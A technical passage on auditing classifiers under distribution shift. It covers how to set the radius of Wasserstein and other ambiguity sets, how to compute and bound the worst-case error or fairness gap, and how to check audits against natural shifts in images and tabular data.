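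Another option is to assign a finite distance to a label change, as *TPO* does with a separate distance for reversing which of two answers people preferred. If an order-1 ball has a single radius that limits input and label changes together, and each reversal counts as a distance of 2, a radius of 0.2 allows 10% of the labels to flip. Even a perfect model would then have a worst-case error of at least 10%. This option suits cases where the labels may be noisy or the labelling rule may change, but it doesn't determine the true label of a moved input.

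### Two purposes for the radius

A *statistical radius* allows for sampling error, the difference between a finite sample and its source, so it should shrink as data accumulate. A *shift radius* allows for expected change between the audit and later use. If a clinic is about to admit older patients, more records of its present patients won't make that change smaller.

Much of the theory concerns the first purpose. Li, Mao and colleagues (2026) note in *Statistical Properties of Robust Learning under Distributional Shifts* that most existing guarantees need the radius to vanish as the sample grows, so the method protects against overfitting but not against shifts of a noticeable size. An auditor who copies a radius from such a theorem therefore makes no allowance for a change in the distribution.

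Gotoh, Kim and Lim (2025), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization Is a Multi-Objective Problem*, object to fixed confidence levels even for choosing decisions. A level such as 95% doesn't depend on the loss, and they see no reason why it should lead to good results on new data. They propose plotting expected cost against *worst-case sensitivity*, the initial rate at which the worst-case cost rises as the set grows from zero size, and choosing the size from that curve. An audit evaluates a fixed model, which gives only one point on the plot, so the curve can't be used to select the audit's radius. The sensitivity is still worth reporting. At order 1 in the five-point example, each 0.01 of radius adds one percentage point of error, up to a radius of 0.2.

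### How fast a statistical radius shrinks

The classical approach makes the ball large enough to contain the true distribution with a chosen confidence. For $n$ independent draws from a distribution with light tails in $d$ dimensions, the order-1 radius that theory requires shrinks like

$$n^{-1/\max\{2,\,d\}}$$

In one or two dimensions, halving the radius takes about four times as much data. At $d = 100$ it takes $2^{100}$, or about $10^{30}$, times as much, so no realistic amount of data would shrink the radius noticeably.

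Several replies reach a rate of about $n^{-1/2}$ by no longer requiring the ball to contain the true distribution. Fang and colleagues describe three of these results:

- In 2019, Blanchet and co-authors required only that the ball contain some distribution with the same best decision as the true one. Their result holds in the limit of large samples.
- In the same year, Shafieezadeh-Abadeh and co-authors covered certain linear models, including logistic regression. There the worst case equals the average loss plus a penalty on the size of the weights, so matching distributions in high dimensions is unnecessary.
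- In 2023, Gao gave a finite-sample result for more general losses. It requires a condition on the source distribution that limits how strongly averages can fluctuate, and the bound depends on how much the loss varies instead of on the number of dimensions.

Targeted metrics reach a similar rate by limiting the losses directly. Li and colleagues also show that the sampling error in their bounds shrinks at the rate $n^{-1/2}$ when the inputs are bounded, the losses are bounded and have limited steepness, and the set of possible decisions isn't too complex.

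For the error rate of one fixed model, a short argument is enough. By the dual formula for Wasserstein balls, the worst-case error depends on the data only through each input's distance to the nearest failure. That distance is a single number, however many dimensions the input has. The Dvoretzky-Kiefer-Wolfowitz inequality limits how far the sample distribution of a single number can stray from the true one. It follows that, with 95% confidence, the worst-case error around the sample differs from the worst-case error around the true source by at most

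$$\sqrt{\frac{\log 40}{2n}}$$

at every radius simultaneously. With 10,000 independent inputs, this is 1.4 percentage points. With five inputs it is 61 points, which is a fair measure of how little five inputs can establish.

An auditor can therefore set the radius to cover only the expected shift and add this margin to the resulting error. Adding a classical statistical radius to the shift radius would also be valid, but in high dimensions the statistical radius would be much larger than the shift radius. The argument applies when the auditor fixed the model and the cost before drawing the data and can compute the distances to failure exactly.

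### Setting a shift radius from past shifts

The most defensible evidence of how much the source will change is how much it has changed before. With one numerical input and samples of equal size, the order-1 distance is the average absolute difference between the samples after sorting both and pairing their values in order. If the source produced 1, 2, 3, 3 and 4 in an earlier year and 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 in the latest year, the differences are 0, 0, 0, 1 and 1, and the distance is 0.4.

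Samples this small can differ by that much by chance, so the auditor needs larger samples and a baseline. Randomly splitting one year's records into two halves and measuring the distance between them gives the distance to expect when there is no shift. In high dimensions, this baseline can make up most of the measured distance. For example, two samples of photographs from the same camera share no images, so their pixel distance is large even when nothing has changed. In such cases, it is better to measure the shift on a few meaningful summaries, such as brightness and sharpness, and to build the ground cost from the same summaries.

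The procedure then has four steps:

1. Fix the ground cost and the domain.
2. Choose pairs of past periods as far apart as the audit and the end of the model's planned use.
3. Measure the distance for each pair and compare it with the baseline.
4. Take the largest distance, or a high quantile if there are many, and multiply it by a stated safety factor.

Suppose the model in the five-point example will be used for a year, and large samples from six successive years give distances of 0.12, 0.22, 0.16, 0.40 and 0.19, with a baseline of 0.03. The table shows three possible radii.

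| Basis for the radius | Radius | Worst-case error |
|---|---|---|
| Median past change | 0.19 | 19% |
| Largest past change | 0.40 | 30% |
| Largest past change times 1.5 | 0.60 | 40% |

If next year's change is as likely as any of the five past ones to be the largest of the six, it will exceed 0.40 with probability 1/6. Reducing that probability to 5% would take nineteen past changes. The safety factor is meant to compensate for the short history, but no calculation here justifies the value 1.5.

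That factor comes from *Error-Controlled Borrowing from External Data Using Wasserstein Ambiguity Sets* (Kimura and Tamano, 2026), which adds patients from an old clinical trial to the control group of a new one and uses a Wasserstein ball to allow for differences between the two groups. The transport cost is the distance between patients' characteristics plus the change in outcome. In simulations with continuous outcomes, a radius of 1.5 times the measured distance kept the false positive rate at or below 2.8%, close to the intended 2.5%. In one scenario, simply pooling the two trials produced false positives nearly every time. When the trials were alike, the method raised the chance of detecting a true effect from 40% to 77%.

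Their real example shows the risk of setting the radius too small. In two bowel cancer trials, 36.7% of the old control patients responded to treatment, but only 12.8% of the new ones did. Under their cost function, the distance between the two groups must be at least the difference in response rates, 0.239. At radius zero, the method borrowed the equivalent of 294 old patients and estimated a treatment effect of 6.5 percentage points. At 0.05, it borrowed the equivalent of 12 and estimated 15 points. At 0.10 and above, it borrowed none and estimated 15.6 points.

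Kimura and Tamano present the result at radius zero as a good balance between efficiency and validity. That is hard to accept, because setting the radius to zero assumes that the groups are identical, but the data show a gap of 24 points. Their plot of results against the radius is more useful, since it shows how quickly the conclusion changes with the radius. They also say that radii estimated from data need more theory.

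### Radii that are too small or too large

In August 2026, Li and colleagues studied how a decision performs when the radius used to make it does not match the real shift. Their bound on the extra loss after a shift has one term for the part of the shift that lies outside the ball and another for the loss due to caution. A larger radius reduces the first term until the ball reaches the new distribution and the term becomes zero. The second term never falls as the radius grows, so enlarging the ball beyond that point can only make the bound worse.

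They tested this on a shop that orders two products, where running out of the second costs more than running out of the first. Mean demand shifted by 16 units, and they tried assumed shifts from a third of that to four times as much. With the full Wasserstein ball, the robust order would have been the same as the ordinary one, so they limited the ambiguity set to normal distributions with different means.

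When demand rose mainly for the second product, robust orders did better than ordinary ones, but their results worsened if the assumed shift was far too large. When demand rose mainly for the first product, robust ordering protected the wrong product, which did little harm at small radii but increasing harm at large ones.

In a second simulation, ten shops could order stock early or pay 30 per unit for emergency supplies. A radius that was too small generally still reduced the total cost compared with ordinary ordering. When early stock cost only 5 per unit and the radius was too large, the shops ordered so much early stock that robust ordering cost substantially more than ordinary ordering. This disadvantage shrank as the price of early stock rose to 20. Li and colleagues also tested robust satisficing, which sets an acceptable loss and limits how fast the loss can exceed it as the distribution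 moves away from the data. It did better than a Wasserstein radius when the assumed shift was much too small.

These simulations use normally distributed demand, and Li and colleagues say that their rules for setting the radius may not be the best in practice. The simulations also study decisions that change with the radius. A fixed model behaves the same whatever radius the auditor picks, so a poor choice distorts only the audit report.

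If the radius is too small, the audit understates how high the error could go. In the five-point example, an auditor who chose 0.2 would report a worst-case error of 20%, but a real shift of 0.4 could raise the error to 30%. If the radius is too large, the audit no longer distinguishes good models from bad ones. At radius 0.2, the model that fails at 6 has a worst-case error of 20%, compared with 4% for one that fails only from 10 upwards. At radius 2, the errors are 80% and 37%, and at radius 7 both are 100%. An auditor who can't defend any particular radius can instead look for the smallest shift that makes the error unacceptable.

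## Computing the worst case and reading the result

Once the auditor has fixed the set, they search for bad inputs near each record, then calculate how much probability to put on them. The second step is usually easy, but for a large neural network the search is usually too hard to complete exactly. An audit report should therefore state whether its figure is an exact value, a lower bound or an upper bound.

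### From the loss to a list of inputs

The auditor first chooses a loss. The error rate is easiest to interpret, but a gradient search can't use it. For neural networks, auditors search with a graded loss such as cross-entropy, then count the errors on the inputs they find. Cross-entropy is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the right answer. A proven upper limit on the expected cross-entropy also limits the error rate. When a classifier picks the wrong class, the right one has a probability of at most one half, so the cross-entropy is at least $\log 2$, or about 0.69. If the expected cross-entropy can't exceed 0.1, the error rate can't exceed 0.1/0.69, or about 14%.

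The auditor then solves the dual, which includes searching for the best move for each record. The solution gives each record's destination and, if the set allows reweighting, its new weight. From these, the auditor can recompute the resulting distribution's total cost and expected loss. If the calculation is exact, the cost is within the radius and the loss equals the dual value.

In the last step, the auditor sorts the records by how much each adds to the worst-case risk and compares the original and altered versions of the top ones. An expert who knows the data can then judge whether the altered records could exist and whether the model's answers to them are wrong.

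### Which losses allow exact solutions

When the audit measures an error rate, the only hard part is finding the distance from each record to the nearest failure. For a linear classifier, which decides by the sign of $w \cdot x + b$, the Euclidean distance to the decision boundary is $|w \cdot x + b| / \lVert w \rVert$. Given these distances, the sorting procedure described earlier computes the worst case over a Wasserstein ball. For a set that allows records to be both moved and reweighted, Blanchet and colleagues reduce the rest of the calculation to a convex problem in one variable.

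They also solve the problem exactly for losses made of several linear pieces, such as the hinge loss of a linear support vector machine. Let one piece have slope $a$, let $h$ be the multiplier on the loss, and let the penalty for moving a record by $v$ be $\theta_1 \lVert v \rVert^2$. The best move maximises

$$h\, a \cdot v - \theta_1 \lVert v \rVert^2$$

The solution is $v = h a / (2\theta_1)$, with a gain of $h^2 \lVert a \rVert^2 / (4\theta_1)$. If the loss is the maximum of several such pieces, the auditor computes the best move for each piece and keeps the largest result. Standard optimisation software can then find the multiplier.

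There is no such shortcut for a deep network, because its loss can have many peaks around a record. A gradient search climbs from its starting point to a nearby peak and stops. In the five-point example, a search with a graded loss might start at 5, stop at a small peak at 4.8 and miss the failure at 6.

For deep networks, Blanchet and colleagues alternate between several gradient steps on the altered inputs and one step on the multiplier. This procedure converges to the true optimum if each search over altered inputs comes close to its maximum. The auditor has no general way to check that condition for an ordinary deep network.

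### Lower bounds and upper bounds

The worst-case risk is at least as high as the risk under any distribution in the set. A gradient search therefore gives a valid lower bound on the worst-case risk, provided the auditor confirms that the distribution it found is within the radius and that the labels are right.

An upper bound requires a certificate, which is a proof that covers every distribution in the set. A simple one uses the gap between the score of the correct class and the next highest score. If the gap is 3 at some record and provably changes by at most 2 per unit of distance, no failure lies within 1.5 units of that record. For deep networks, the provable bound on the rate of change is often much higher than the actual rate, so the certified distance can be much shorter than the actual distance to the nearest failure.

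With both kinds of information, an auditor can bracket the worst case. Suppose that in the five-point example a search finds a failure at 6.5, and a proof shows that the model is right on every input below 5.8. Sorting by the distances to 6.5 gives a lower bound on the worst-case error, and sorting by the distances to 5.8 gives an upper bound. These are the results at order 1:

| Radius | Lower bound from the search | Exact worst-case error | Upper bound from the proof |
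|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 13.3% | 20% | 22.2% |
| 0.4 | 24% | 30% | 33.3% |
| 0.6 | 32% | 40% | 42.9% |

At radius 0.2, the auditor may claim that the error can reach at least 13.3% and that no distribution in the ball raises it above 22.2%. The model passes if the client tolerates 25%. It fails if the client tolerates only 10%, and the auditor can show a failing input as evidence. If the limit is 15%, the audit is undecided until someone finds a closer failing input or proves a lower upper bound.

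If a search finds no failure, the result supports only the claim that this search found none. A high upper bound doesn't show that the model fails, because the proof may be weak. Both bounds apply to the ball around the sample, so a claim about the source also needs the statistical margin from the previous section.

The dual formula does not produce a certificate when its inputs come from a search that may miss harmful moves. In the earlier upper bound of $0.75r + 0.05$ for the five points, the 0.05 comes from moving 5 to 6. If the search misses that move, the formula gives $0.75r$, which is 15% at radius 0.2, below the true 20%, and 45% at radius 0.6, above the true 40%. Without a proof for the inner search, an auditor should report the error of the distribution actually found.

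### What black-box access permits

An auditor with black-box access can still obtain lower bounds, because checking a candidate input takes only a query and a correct label. Good candidates are hard to find without gradients, but if the model returns scores, the auditor can estimate a gradient by changing one input value at a time. For an image in the CIFAR-10 format, that takes 3,073 queries per step, so 20 steps on each of 1,000 images would take about 61 million queries.

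If the model returns only labels, the auditor can start from a record the model classifies correctly and a distant input it misclassifies, then repeatedly test the midpoint between the latest correctly classified input and the latest misclassified one. Ten queries narrow the location of a failure to about a thousandth of the original distance. This finds a failure on the line between the two starting inputs, but a closer one may lie in another direction.

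Queries alone can't provide a useful upper bound on worst-case error when the domain is continuous. However many inputs the auditor tests, a different model could give the same answers to all of them and still fail within a billionth of a unit of every record, so its worst-case error would be 100% at any practical radius. To rule this out, the auditor needs either a domain small enough to test completely or verified information about the model's structure. For example, if a model's score is known to be linear in $d$ input values, $d + 1$ well-chosen queries that return exact scores are enough to reconstruct it.

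### The smallest shift that causes a given failure rate

The inverse audit of Blanchet and colleagues starts from an unacceptable level of risk and looks for the smallest perturbation that reaches it. With a Wasserstein ball, this means picking an error level on the curve of worst-case error against radius and reading off the smallest radius that reaches it. The table gives this radius, for the order-1 distance, for two models on the five points.

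| Unacceptable error | Model fails from 6 | Model fails from 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| 30% | 0.4 | 1.6 |
| 50% | 0.9 | 2.9 |

The auditor still has to judge whether a shift of the size found is plausible. In the earlier example of yearly changes, the largest past change was 0.40, which is just enough to raise the first model's error to 30%. The second model would need a shift four times as large to reach that error.

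The two bounds are reversed in an inverse audit, which looks for the smallest shift that causes a given failure rate. Finding a distribution that reaches that rate gives an upper bound on the smallest shift, and a certificate gives a lower bound. With the failure found at 6.5 and the proof up to 5.8, the smallest shift that causes a 30% error is between 0.34 and 0.55. An incomplete search overestimates this shift, which makes the model look more stable than it is.

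Blanchet and colleagues measure the shift with the unified transport cost, which puts a price $\theta_1$ on moving records and a price $\theta_2$ on changing their weights. For a Kullback-Leibler penalty and an unacceptable risk $R$, the smallest total cost is

$$\sup_{h \ge 0} \left\{ hR - \theta_2 \log \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \exp\!\left(\frac{g_h(x_i)}{\theta_2}\right) \right\}, \qquad g_h(x_i) = \sup_x \big[h\,\ell(x) - \theta_1 d(x, x_i)\big]$$

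The multiplier $h$ is the value placed on a unit of loss. With both penalty weights at 2 and $R = 0.3$, the best $h$ for the five points is about 3.08. The record at 5 moves to 6 because the penalty for that move is 2, which is less than $h$, while the record at 4 stays because moving it to 6 has a penalty of at least 4. The worst case also raises the probability of the moved record from 0.2 to 0.3. The total penalty is about 0.656, of which 0.6 comes from the move and 0.056 from the reweighting.

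If the auditor forbids moves, the answer is infinite, which shows only that the data contain no failures.

### Moved inputs and changed weights in practice

Blanchet and colleagues first applied the method to a two-dimensional toy problem. They drew 100 points for each of two classes from normal distributions centred at (2, 2) and (−1, −1), and fitted a logistic regression. They then looked for the smallest perturbation that would raise its error rate from 1% to 30%.

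When Blanchet and colleagues allowed only reweighting, most of the added weight went to a few points near the decision boundary. When they allowed only moves, many points shifted. With error rate as the loss, those points all stopped near the boundary, since moving farther would increase the penalty without adding errors. With a graded loss and equal penalties for moving and reweighting, the points moved moderately and the weights stayed more even. They consider this mixture the most reasonable basis for evaluating a model, but that is a judgement about which shifts are plausible, which a toy problem can't settle.

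The calculation also shows how much of the added risk comes from each kind of change. Blanchet and colleagues first compute the risk after moving the records but keeping their original weights. The rise from the measured risk comes from the moved inputs, and any further rise comes from the changed weights. In the five-point example with a target of 30%, moving an input from 5 to 6 adds 20 percentage points and reweighting adds 10.

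This split depends on the order of the steps. If the auditor reweights the five original points first, the error stays at zero, and the later move accounts for all 30 points of error. The split is still useful for comparing models if the auditor always uses the same order, but it does not measure two independent causes.

The income study trained small neural networks on 2,000 California census records to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year, and evaluated them on another 2,000. As expected, lowering the penalty for moving inputs increased the part of the added risk that came from moved inputs, and lowering the penalty for reweighting increased the part that came from reweighting.

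They then compared ordinary training with two robust methods. Adversarial training fits the model to altered inputs, while tilted training gives more weight to records with high losses. Both robust methods produced more stable networks than ordinary training. Adversarial training did better when moving inputs carried a small penalty, and tilted training did better when reweighting records did. The same pattern appeared in data on public health insurance and in records of 6,882 COVID-19 patients in Brazil. An audit that permits only one kind of change could therefore rank the two methods in the wrong order for a clinic that faces the other kind.

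However, the income study used an extreme failure threshold, an expected cross-entropy of 3, which corresponds to giving the right answer a typical probability of about 5%. A model that always answers 50-50 has a cross-entropy of 0.69. The methods might rank differently at a threshold closer to what a user would find unacceptable. The study also relied on gradient search, the same kind of search used in adversarial training, so some of adversarial training's advantage might come from making failures harder to find instead of removing them.

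The method can also test one feature at a time by assigning an infinite distance to any change in the others. In the income data, both models that Blanchet and colleagues tested were notably sensitive to the indicator for "American Indian". They then checked accuracy by racial group and found that the neural network was right for 82% of people overall but only 72% in its worst group. That check matters because the indicator is either 0 or 1 in real records but the distance treats it as continuous, so the calculation could have found a sensitivity at a value such as 0.4, which no person has.

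### A Wasserstein audit of group fairness

Ehyaei, Farnadi and Samadi (2025), in *From Fragile to Certified*, audit the gap between two groups in how often a classifier gives a positive answer, rather than an error rate. Several common fairness measures are versions of this gap, computed on different records. Demographic parity compares all members of each group, while equal opportunity compares only those whose true label is positive. A classifier meets their standard, called $\varepsilon$-Wasserstein distributional fairness, if the gap is at most $\varepsilon$ for every distribution in a Wasserstein ball around the data.

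They put an infinite cost on changing a person's group or true label, so the groups keep their sizes. The worst case then moves people across the decision boundary, for example by turning rejections into acceptances in one group and acceptances into rejections in the other. Their algorithm, DRUNE, has two stages:

1. It computes each record's distance to the decision boundary.
2. It moves records in order of how much each widens the gap per unit of transport cost, until the budget runs out.

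The auditor runs the second stage once for each direction of the gap and takes the larger result.

Suppose the five points are applicants' scores and the model accepts scores of 6 or more. Those scoring 4 and 5 belong to one group, and those scoring 1, 2 and 3 to the other. The model rejects all five, so the measured gap is zero. At order 1 and radius 0.2, the worst case moves the score of 5 to 6, which raises the first group's acceptance rate to 50% and the gap to 50 percentage points, though only 20% of applicants changed. Each record in a small group has a large effect on that group's rate, so Ehyaei and colleagues find the standard harder to meet when a minority is small.

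The gap can also grow quickly at small radii. Ehyaei and colleagues show that the added gap at order 2 grows like the square of the radius if both groups' records stay some minimum distance from the boundary. If records lie arbitrarily close to the boundary, the gap grows more like the radius to the power 2/3. At a radius of 0.01, these terms are 0.0001 and about 0.046, before multiplying by constants that depend on the data.

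Ehyaei and colleagues prove a finite-sample theorem about the population that produced the audit data. If the sample is large enough, then with a chosen probability the worst-case gap around the sample is at least as large as the true gap in that population, for every classifier in the family. The inequality compares the worst case only with the unshifted population, although they describe it as a guarantee under distribution shift. A second result limits how far the sample's worst case can exceed the population's worst case at a slightly larger radius. This limits excessive caution but does not certify the gap under every shift.

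The theorem also requires the radius to exceed $\alpha/\sqrt{N}$ for $N$ records. The constant $\alpha$, from an earlier theorem, is at least 48 times a measure of how varied the classifiers in the family are. The main experiment described below uses 1,000 records and a radius of 0.01, so the theorem would cover it only if $\alpha$ were below 0.32, which is unlikely.

Ehyaei and colleagues used eight datasets covering income, marketing, health, credit, law school admissions and photographs of faces. They first measured how unstable ordinary fairness figures are by drawing samples of 1,000 records, 10,000 times per setting. Even with the same classifier, the figures varied widely, especially on HELOC, a set of applications for home-equity credit.

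Each run of the main experiment drew 1,000 HELOC records, trained a support vector machine, and compared its worst-case gap at order 2 and radius 0.01 with its gap on the full dataset. Over 10,000 runs, the worst-case gap was usually larger, as intended, but the paper doesn't state how often. The appendix lists a radius of 0.001 and 1,000 runs instead, which makes it harder to judge how cautious the method is. The experiment tested protection against sampling error, not against a change in the data source.

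Whether DRUNE's result is a certificate depends on the first stage, which computes distances to the decision boundary. These distances are exact for a linear classifier. For a neural network, the algorithm uses Newton's method, which may find a boundary point that isn't the nearest one. The computed distance is then too long and the computed worst-case gap too small, so the result is a lower bound on the true gap.

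### Shifting the average of one feature

*Evaluating Black-Box Vulnerabilities with Wasserstein-Constrained Data Perturbations* (Monteiro and Loubes, 2026) uses a method that needs only queries to the model. The auditor chooses a new average for one feature, such as age, and finds the distribution with that average that is closest to the data in order-2 Wasserstein distance. The solution adds the same amount to that feature in every record, because equal shifts have the smallest average square of all shifts that produce the new average.

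The resulting distribution doesn't depend on the model, so it is a stress test and not a worst case. In the five-point example, raising the average from 3 to 4 shifts the inputs to 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6, and the error is 20%. The shifted distribution lies within an order-2 ball of radius 1, where the worst-case error is 40%. If the auditor knows the right answers for the shifted inputs, the error on them is a lower bound on the worst-case error in that ball.

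Monteiro and Loubes tested four kinds of classifier on the Adult Income data, which has 48,842 records and 37 features. They trained on 80% of the records and shifted the remaining 20%. For each feature, they tried 21 target averages from its 5th to its 95th percentile. Raising the average years of education increased the share of people predicted to earn more than $50,000. Raising the average age had the same effect until the average reached about 50. Large shifts in either feature, up or down, changed nearly 10% of the predictions.

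Monteiro and Loubes also compared their method, which moves the records, with one that reaches the same average age by reweighting real records. With both methods, the model predicted high income more often as the average age rose, but only moving the records produced a peak in middle age. They consider the peak more realistic. But their method makes people older without changing their hours of work or marital status, whereas reweighting uses real older people. The difference in results may therefore come from unlikely combinations of features as much as from how the model treats age.

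For images, they shifted the average brightness of Fashion-MNIST, a collection of 70,000 small greyscale pictures of clothing. Their network had 91% accuracy on the original test images. Brightening them changed almost 20% of the predictions, while darkening them had little effect. In the brighter images, the network predicted fewer sandals and sneakers and more ankle boots. Adding the same amount to every pixel can produce values outside the valid range, so they cut those values off at the limits. The resulting images are valid, but they are no longer exactly the closest ones with the chosen average.

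These figures measure changes in predictions, not accuracy, because Monteiro and Loubes have no true labels for the altered inputs. Such labels are hard to get for the income data, since nobody knows what a person would earn with four more years of education. But they could have kept the original labels for the images, since a brighter picture of a sandal still shows a sandal. With those labels, their figures imply an error rate between about 11% and 29% after brightening. The rate would be about 11% if all the original errors, about 9% of the images, became correct, and about 29% if every changed prediction had been correct before.

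A shift can also hide a problem. In the income data, the model predicted high incomes less often for women than for men. Raising everyone's average capital gain brought the ratio between the two rates closer to one without changing the model. An auditor who lets the model's owner supply the test data could therefore see a fairer result than the model would give on the intended population.

### Signs that a calculation has gone wrong

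If a gradient search gives different results from different starting points, at least some of the runs have missed the worst case. Each run gives a lower bound on the worst-case error, so the highest valid result is the one to report. An average would be a weaker bound. Suppose three searches from the input 5 find failures at 6.1, 6.5 and 6.8. At order 1 and radius 0.2, they give lower bounds of 18.2%, 13.3% and 11.1%, so the worst-case error is at least 18.2%. With many records, the auditor can get a higher bound by keeping the closest failure that any run found for each record and then reallocating the budget. Agreement between runs is reassuring, but it doesn't prove that they found the worst case, because they may all have missed the same failure.

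Impossible records are another sign. Shifting a sample's average age from 39 to its 5th percentile of 19 subtracts 20 years from everyone, so a 17-year-old becomes −3. Image searches often return fractional pixel values that no file can store, so the auditor should round them, recompute the distance and run the model again.

Deleting impossible records from the result isn't enough, because they used part of the budget. In the earlier example of order sizes, a domain of all real numbers gave a worst-case error of 30%, of which 20 points came from the impossible value 0.5. Deleting that value would leave 10%, but correcting the domain and repeating the calculation gives 20%.

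The third sign is a worst case that depends on a few records. In the 200-point toy study, an error of 1% means two wrong answers. To raise the error to 30% by reweighting alone, those two points must together carry 30% of the probability, which takes a Kullback-Leibler divergence of about 0.78 nats. The effective number of points, one over the sum of the squared probabilities, then falls from 200 to about 21. If the auditor removed one of the two failures as a recording error, the smallest harmful shift would rise to about 0.98 nats.

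Blanchet and colleagues saw this sensitivity in their experiments, where the results varied most when moving records was almost forbidden. Repeated runs on the same evaluation data differed little, so most of the variation came from which records were in the sample. An auditor can make the same comparison by repeating the search first on fixed data and then on random resamples. If the results vary much more across resamples, collecting more records will help more than improving the search.

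## Checking the worst case against real failures

An auditor can test an ambiguity set against any past shift or attack if someone kept the inputs and knows the right answers. The auditor measures how far those inputs lie from the nominal distribution, using the same ground cost and order as the audit, and checks whether that distance is within the radius. They then compare the model's loss on those inputs with the reported worst-case risk.

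### A containment test on the five points

Suppose the model in the five-point example is deployed and its first inputs are 1, 2, 3, 4 and 7. It is wrong only on 7, so its error is 20%. The optimal transport plan leaves inputs 1 to 4 in place and moves 5 to 7, which gives an order-1 Wasserstein distance of 0.2 × 2 = 0.4. The ball of radius 0.4 contains this distribution and has a worst-case error of 30%, so the audit passes the test. The real shift caused less error than the worst case because it moved 5 by two units, when one unit was enough to cause a failure.

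No Kullback-Leibler ball around the sample contains these inputs, because the nominal distribution assigns zero probability to 7. The table shows the smallest radius at which each kind of ball contains them.

| Ball | Smallest radius containing the new inputs | Worst-case error at that radius |
|---|---|---|
| Kullback-Leibler | None | Not applicable |
| Reverse Kullback-Leibler | None | Not applicable |
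| Total variation | 0.2 | 20% |
| Hellinger | 0.4 | 36% |
| Wasserstein, order 1 | 0.4 | 30% |
| Wasserstein, order 2 | 0.89 | 35% |
| Wasserstein, infinite order | 2 | 40% |

A reverse Kullback-Leibler ball allows unseen inputs, but it excludes this distribution because the new inputs don't include a 5.

Comparing the errors alone would be misleading. At order 1 and radius 0.2, the worst-case error is 20%, exactly what the model showed in use, yet the ball does not contain the shift. If 4 had also moved to 6, the real error would have been 40%. The auditor therefore needs to know both whether the ball contains the shift and whether the error exceeds the worst case:

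| | Real error at or below the worst case | Real error above the worst case |
|---|---|---|
| **Shift inside the ball** | The audit holds for this shift | The calculation or the labels are wrong |
| **Shift outside the ball** | The figure held by luck | The set left out a harmful change |

This table assumes an exact worst case or a proven upper bound, because a search may have missed a failure.

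The test is circular if the auditor used the same shift to set the radius. In the earlier example of yearly changes, every past year would pass at radius 0.40 because that was the largest past change. The test needs a shift that the auditor did not use in the design.

A set can also fail this check because of sampling alone. A Kullback-Leibler ball around one sample of continuous inputs excludes the next sample even if the source hasn't changed. A fairer test of a reweighting set compares the shares of broad groups, such as ten-year age bands.

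The distance must cover labels as well as inputs. Suppose the new inputs are again 1 to 5, but the right answer at 3 has changed and the model is now wrong there. The distance between the old and new inputs is zero, but the error is 20%. If the ground cost of changing a label is infinite, the distance over inputs and labels together is infinite, and no ball of finite radius contains the shifted data.

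Once the auditor has the distance, it helps to look at which inputs moved. Shifts in tabular data are usually described by comparing averages, but *Towards Explaining Distribution Shifts* (2022) proposes using a transport map, which sends each original input to a new one. In the example, the average rises from 3 to 3.4 and the order-1 distance is 0.4. Both figures would be the same if every input increased by 0.4, but the model would then make no errors. Only the map distinguishes that shift from the one in the example.

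### New photographs and video frames

Recorded shifts are scarce, so auditors often rely on artificial changes and hope the results also hold for natural shifts. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, tested whether they do, using 204 ImageNet classifiers in 213 conditions. The natural shifts used unmodified images, such as those in ImageNetV2, a new test set collected by repeating ImageNet's original procedure. For the synthetic shifts, they altered existing images with noise, blur, simulated weather or small adversarial changes.

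More accurate models usually do better on shifted images too, so the researchers had to separate robustness from ordinary accuracy. They fitted a curve to 78 models with no special robustness training, to predict accuracy on the shifted images from accuracy on the original ones. A model's *effective robustness* is how far its accuracy on the shifted images exceeds that prediction.

Among the other models, effective robustness on ImageNetV2 had a correlation of 0.24 with the measure for image corruptions and −0.05 with the measure for adversarial attacks. A model's resistance to small pixel changes was therefore practically useless for predicting its robustness to new photographs. Some individual corruptions, such as brightness and blur, were better predictors than the average across corruptions, but training on them did not make models substantially more robust to new photographs.

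Video was a partial exception. For each chosen frame, Taori and colleagues found the neighbouring frame on which the model did worst. Models trained against adversarial examples averaged 6.7 percentage points of effective robustness on one video collection and 4.9 on another. But this training also lowered ordinary accuracy. Among ResNet50 models, it lowered accuracy on the worst frames by 8.5 points on the first collection and 0.7 points on the second.

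The containment test suggests that video was different because neighbouring frames are often nearly identical. The adversarial attacks changed each colour value by at most two steps out of 255, or the whole image by a small Euclidean distance, and neighbouring frames come much closer to meeting these limits than a new photograph of another object does. This is an inference from the limits, because the study compared accuracies, not distances between test sets. The study also included no models from distributionally robust training, since none were available for ImageNet.

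More recent results still show a gap between controlled and natural shifts. *An Analysis of Model Robustness across Concurrent Distribution Shifts* (2025) compares networks trained from scratch with those pretrained on other data. Pretraining raised the score of a ResNet50 from 60.1 to 82.6 on datasets with controlled shifts, but only from 52.6 to 67.8 on real-world datasets. The smaller ResNet18 gained 19 points on the controlled datasets and 8 on the real-world ones. Real-world datasets contain several shifts at once, some of which may go unnoticed, so a test that varies a few known factors can exaggerate the benefit of pretraining.

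### Natural shifts in tables

In tabular data, the most common shift may be one that most audits exclude. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023) studied natural shifts in five tabular datasets with 86,000 model configurations in *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts*. The most common was a change in which labels go with given inputs. For example, two people with the same age, job and education may earn different amounts in different states. An ambiguity set that keeps the original labels can't contain such a change, however far it lets the inputs move.

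For the August 2025 revision of their paper, Liu and colleagues tested 60,000 method configurations, including distributionally robust training. They report that implementation details, such as how researchers select a model's settings, affect performance more than the ambiguity set or its radius.

A newer comparison shows that protection against reweighting can fail in a new place. *Parameter-Efficient Distributionally Robust Adaptation of Tabular Foundation Models under Subpopulation Shift* (2026) gives results for models trained in one of three US states and tested in that state or another. The table shows the average score on the worst-served group.

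| Training method | Same state | Another state |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary neural network | 63.7 | 62.6 |
| XGBoost (decision trees) | 66.1 | 64.3 |
| Robust, conditional value-at-risk | 66.4 | 60.9 |
| Robust, chi-square | 65.0 | 60.9 |
| Robust, Kullback-Leibler | 65.0 | 61.2 |

All three robust methods beat the ordinary network when tested in the state that supplied the training data, but did worse than it in another state. The individual differences are uncertain, because the ordinary network's reported spread is 1.4 points in the training state and 2.0 in the other. XGBoost, without robust training, was nearly the best in the training state and the best in the other.

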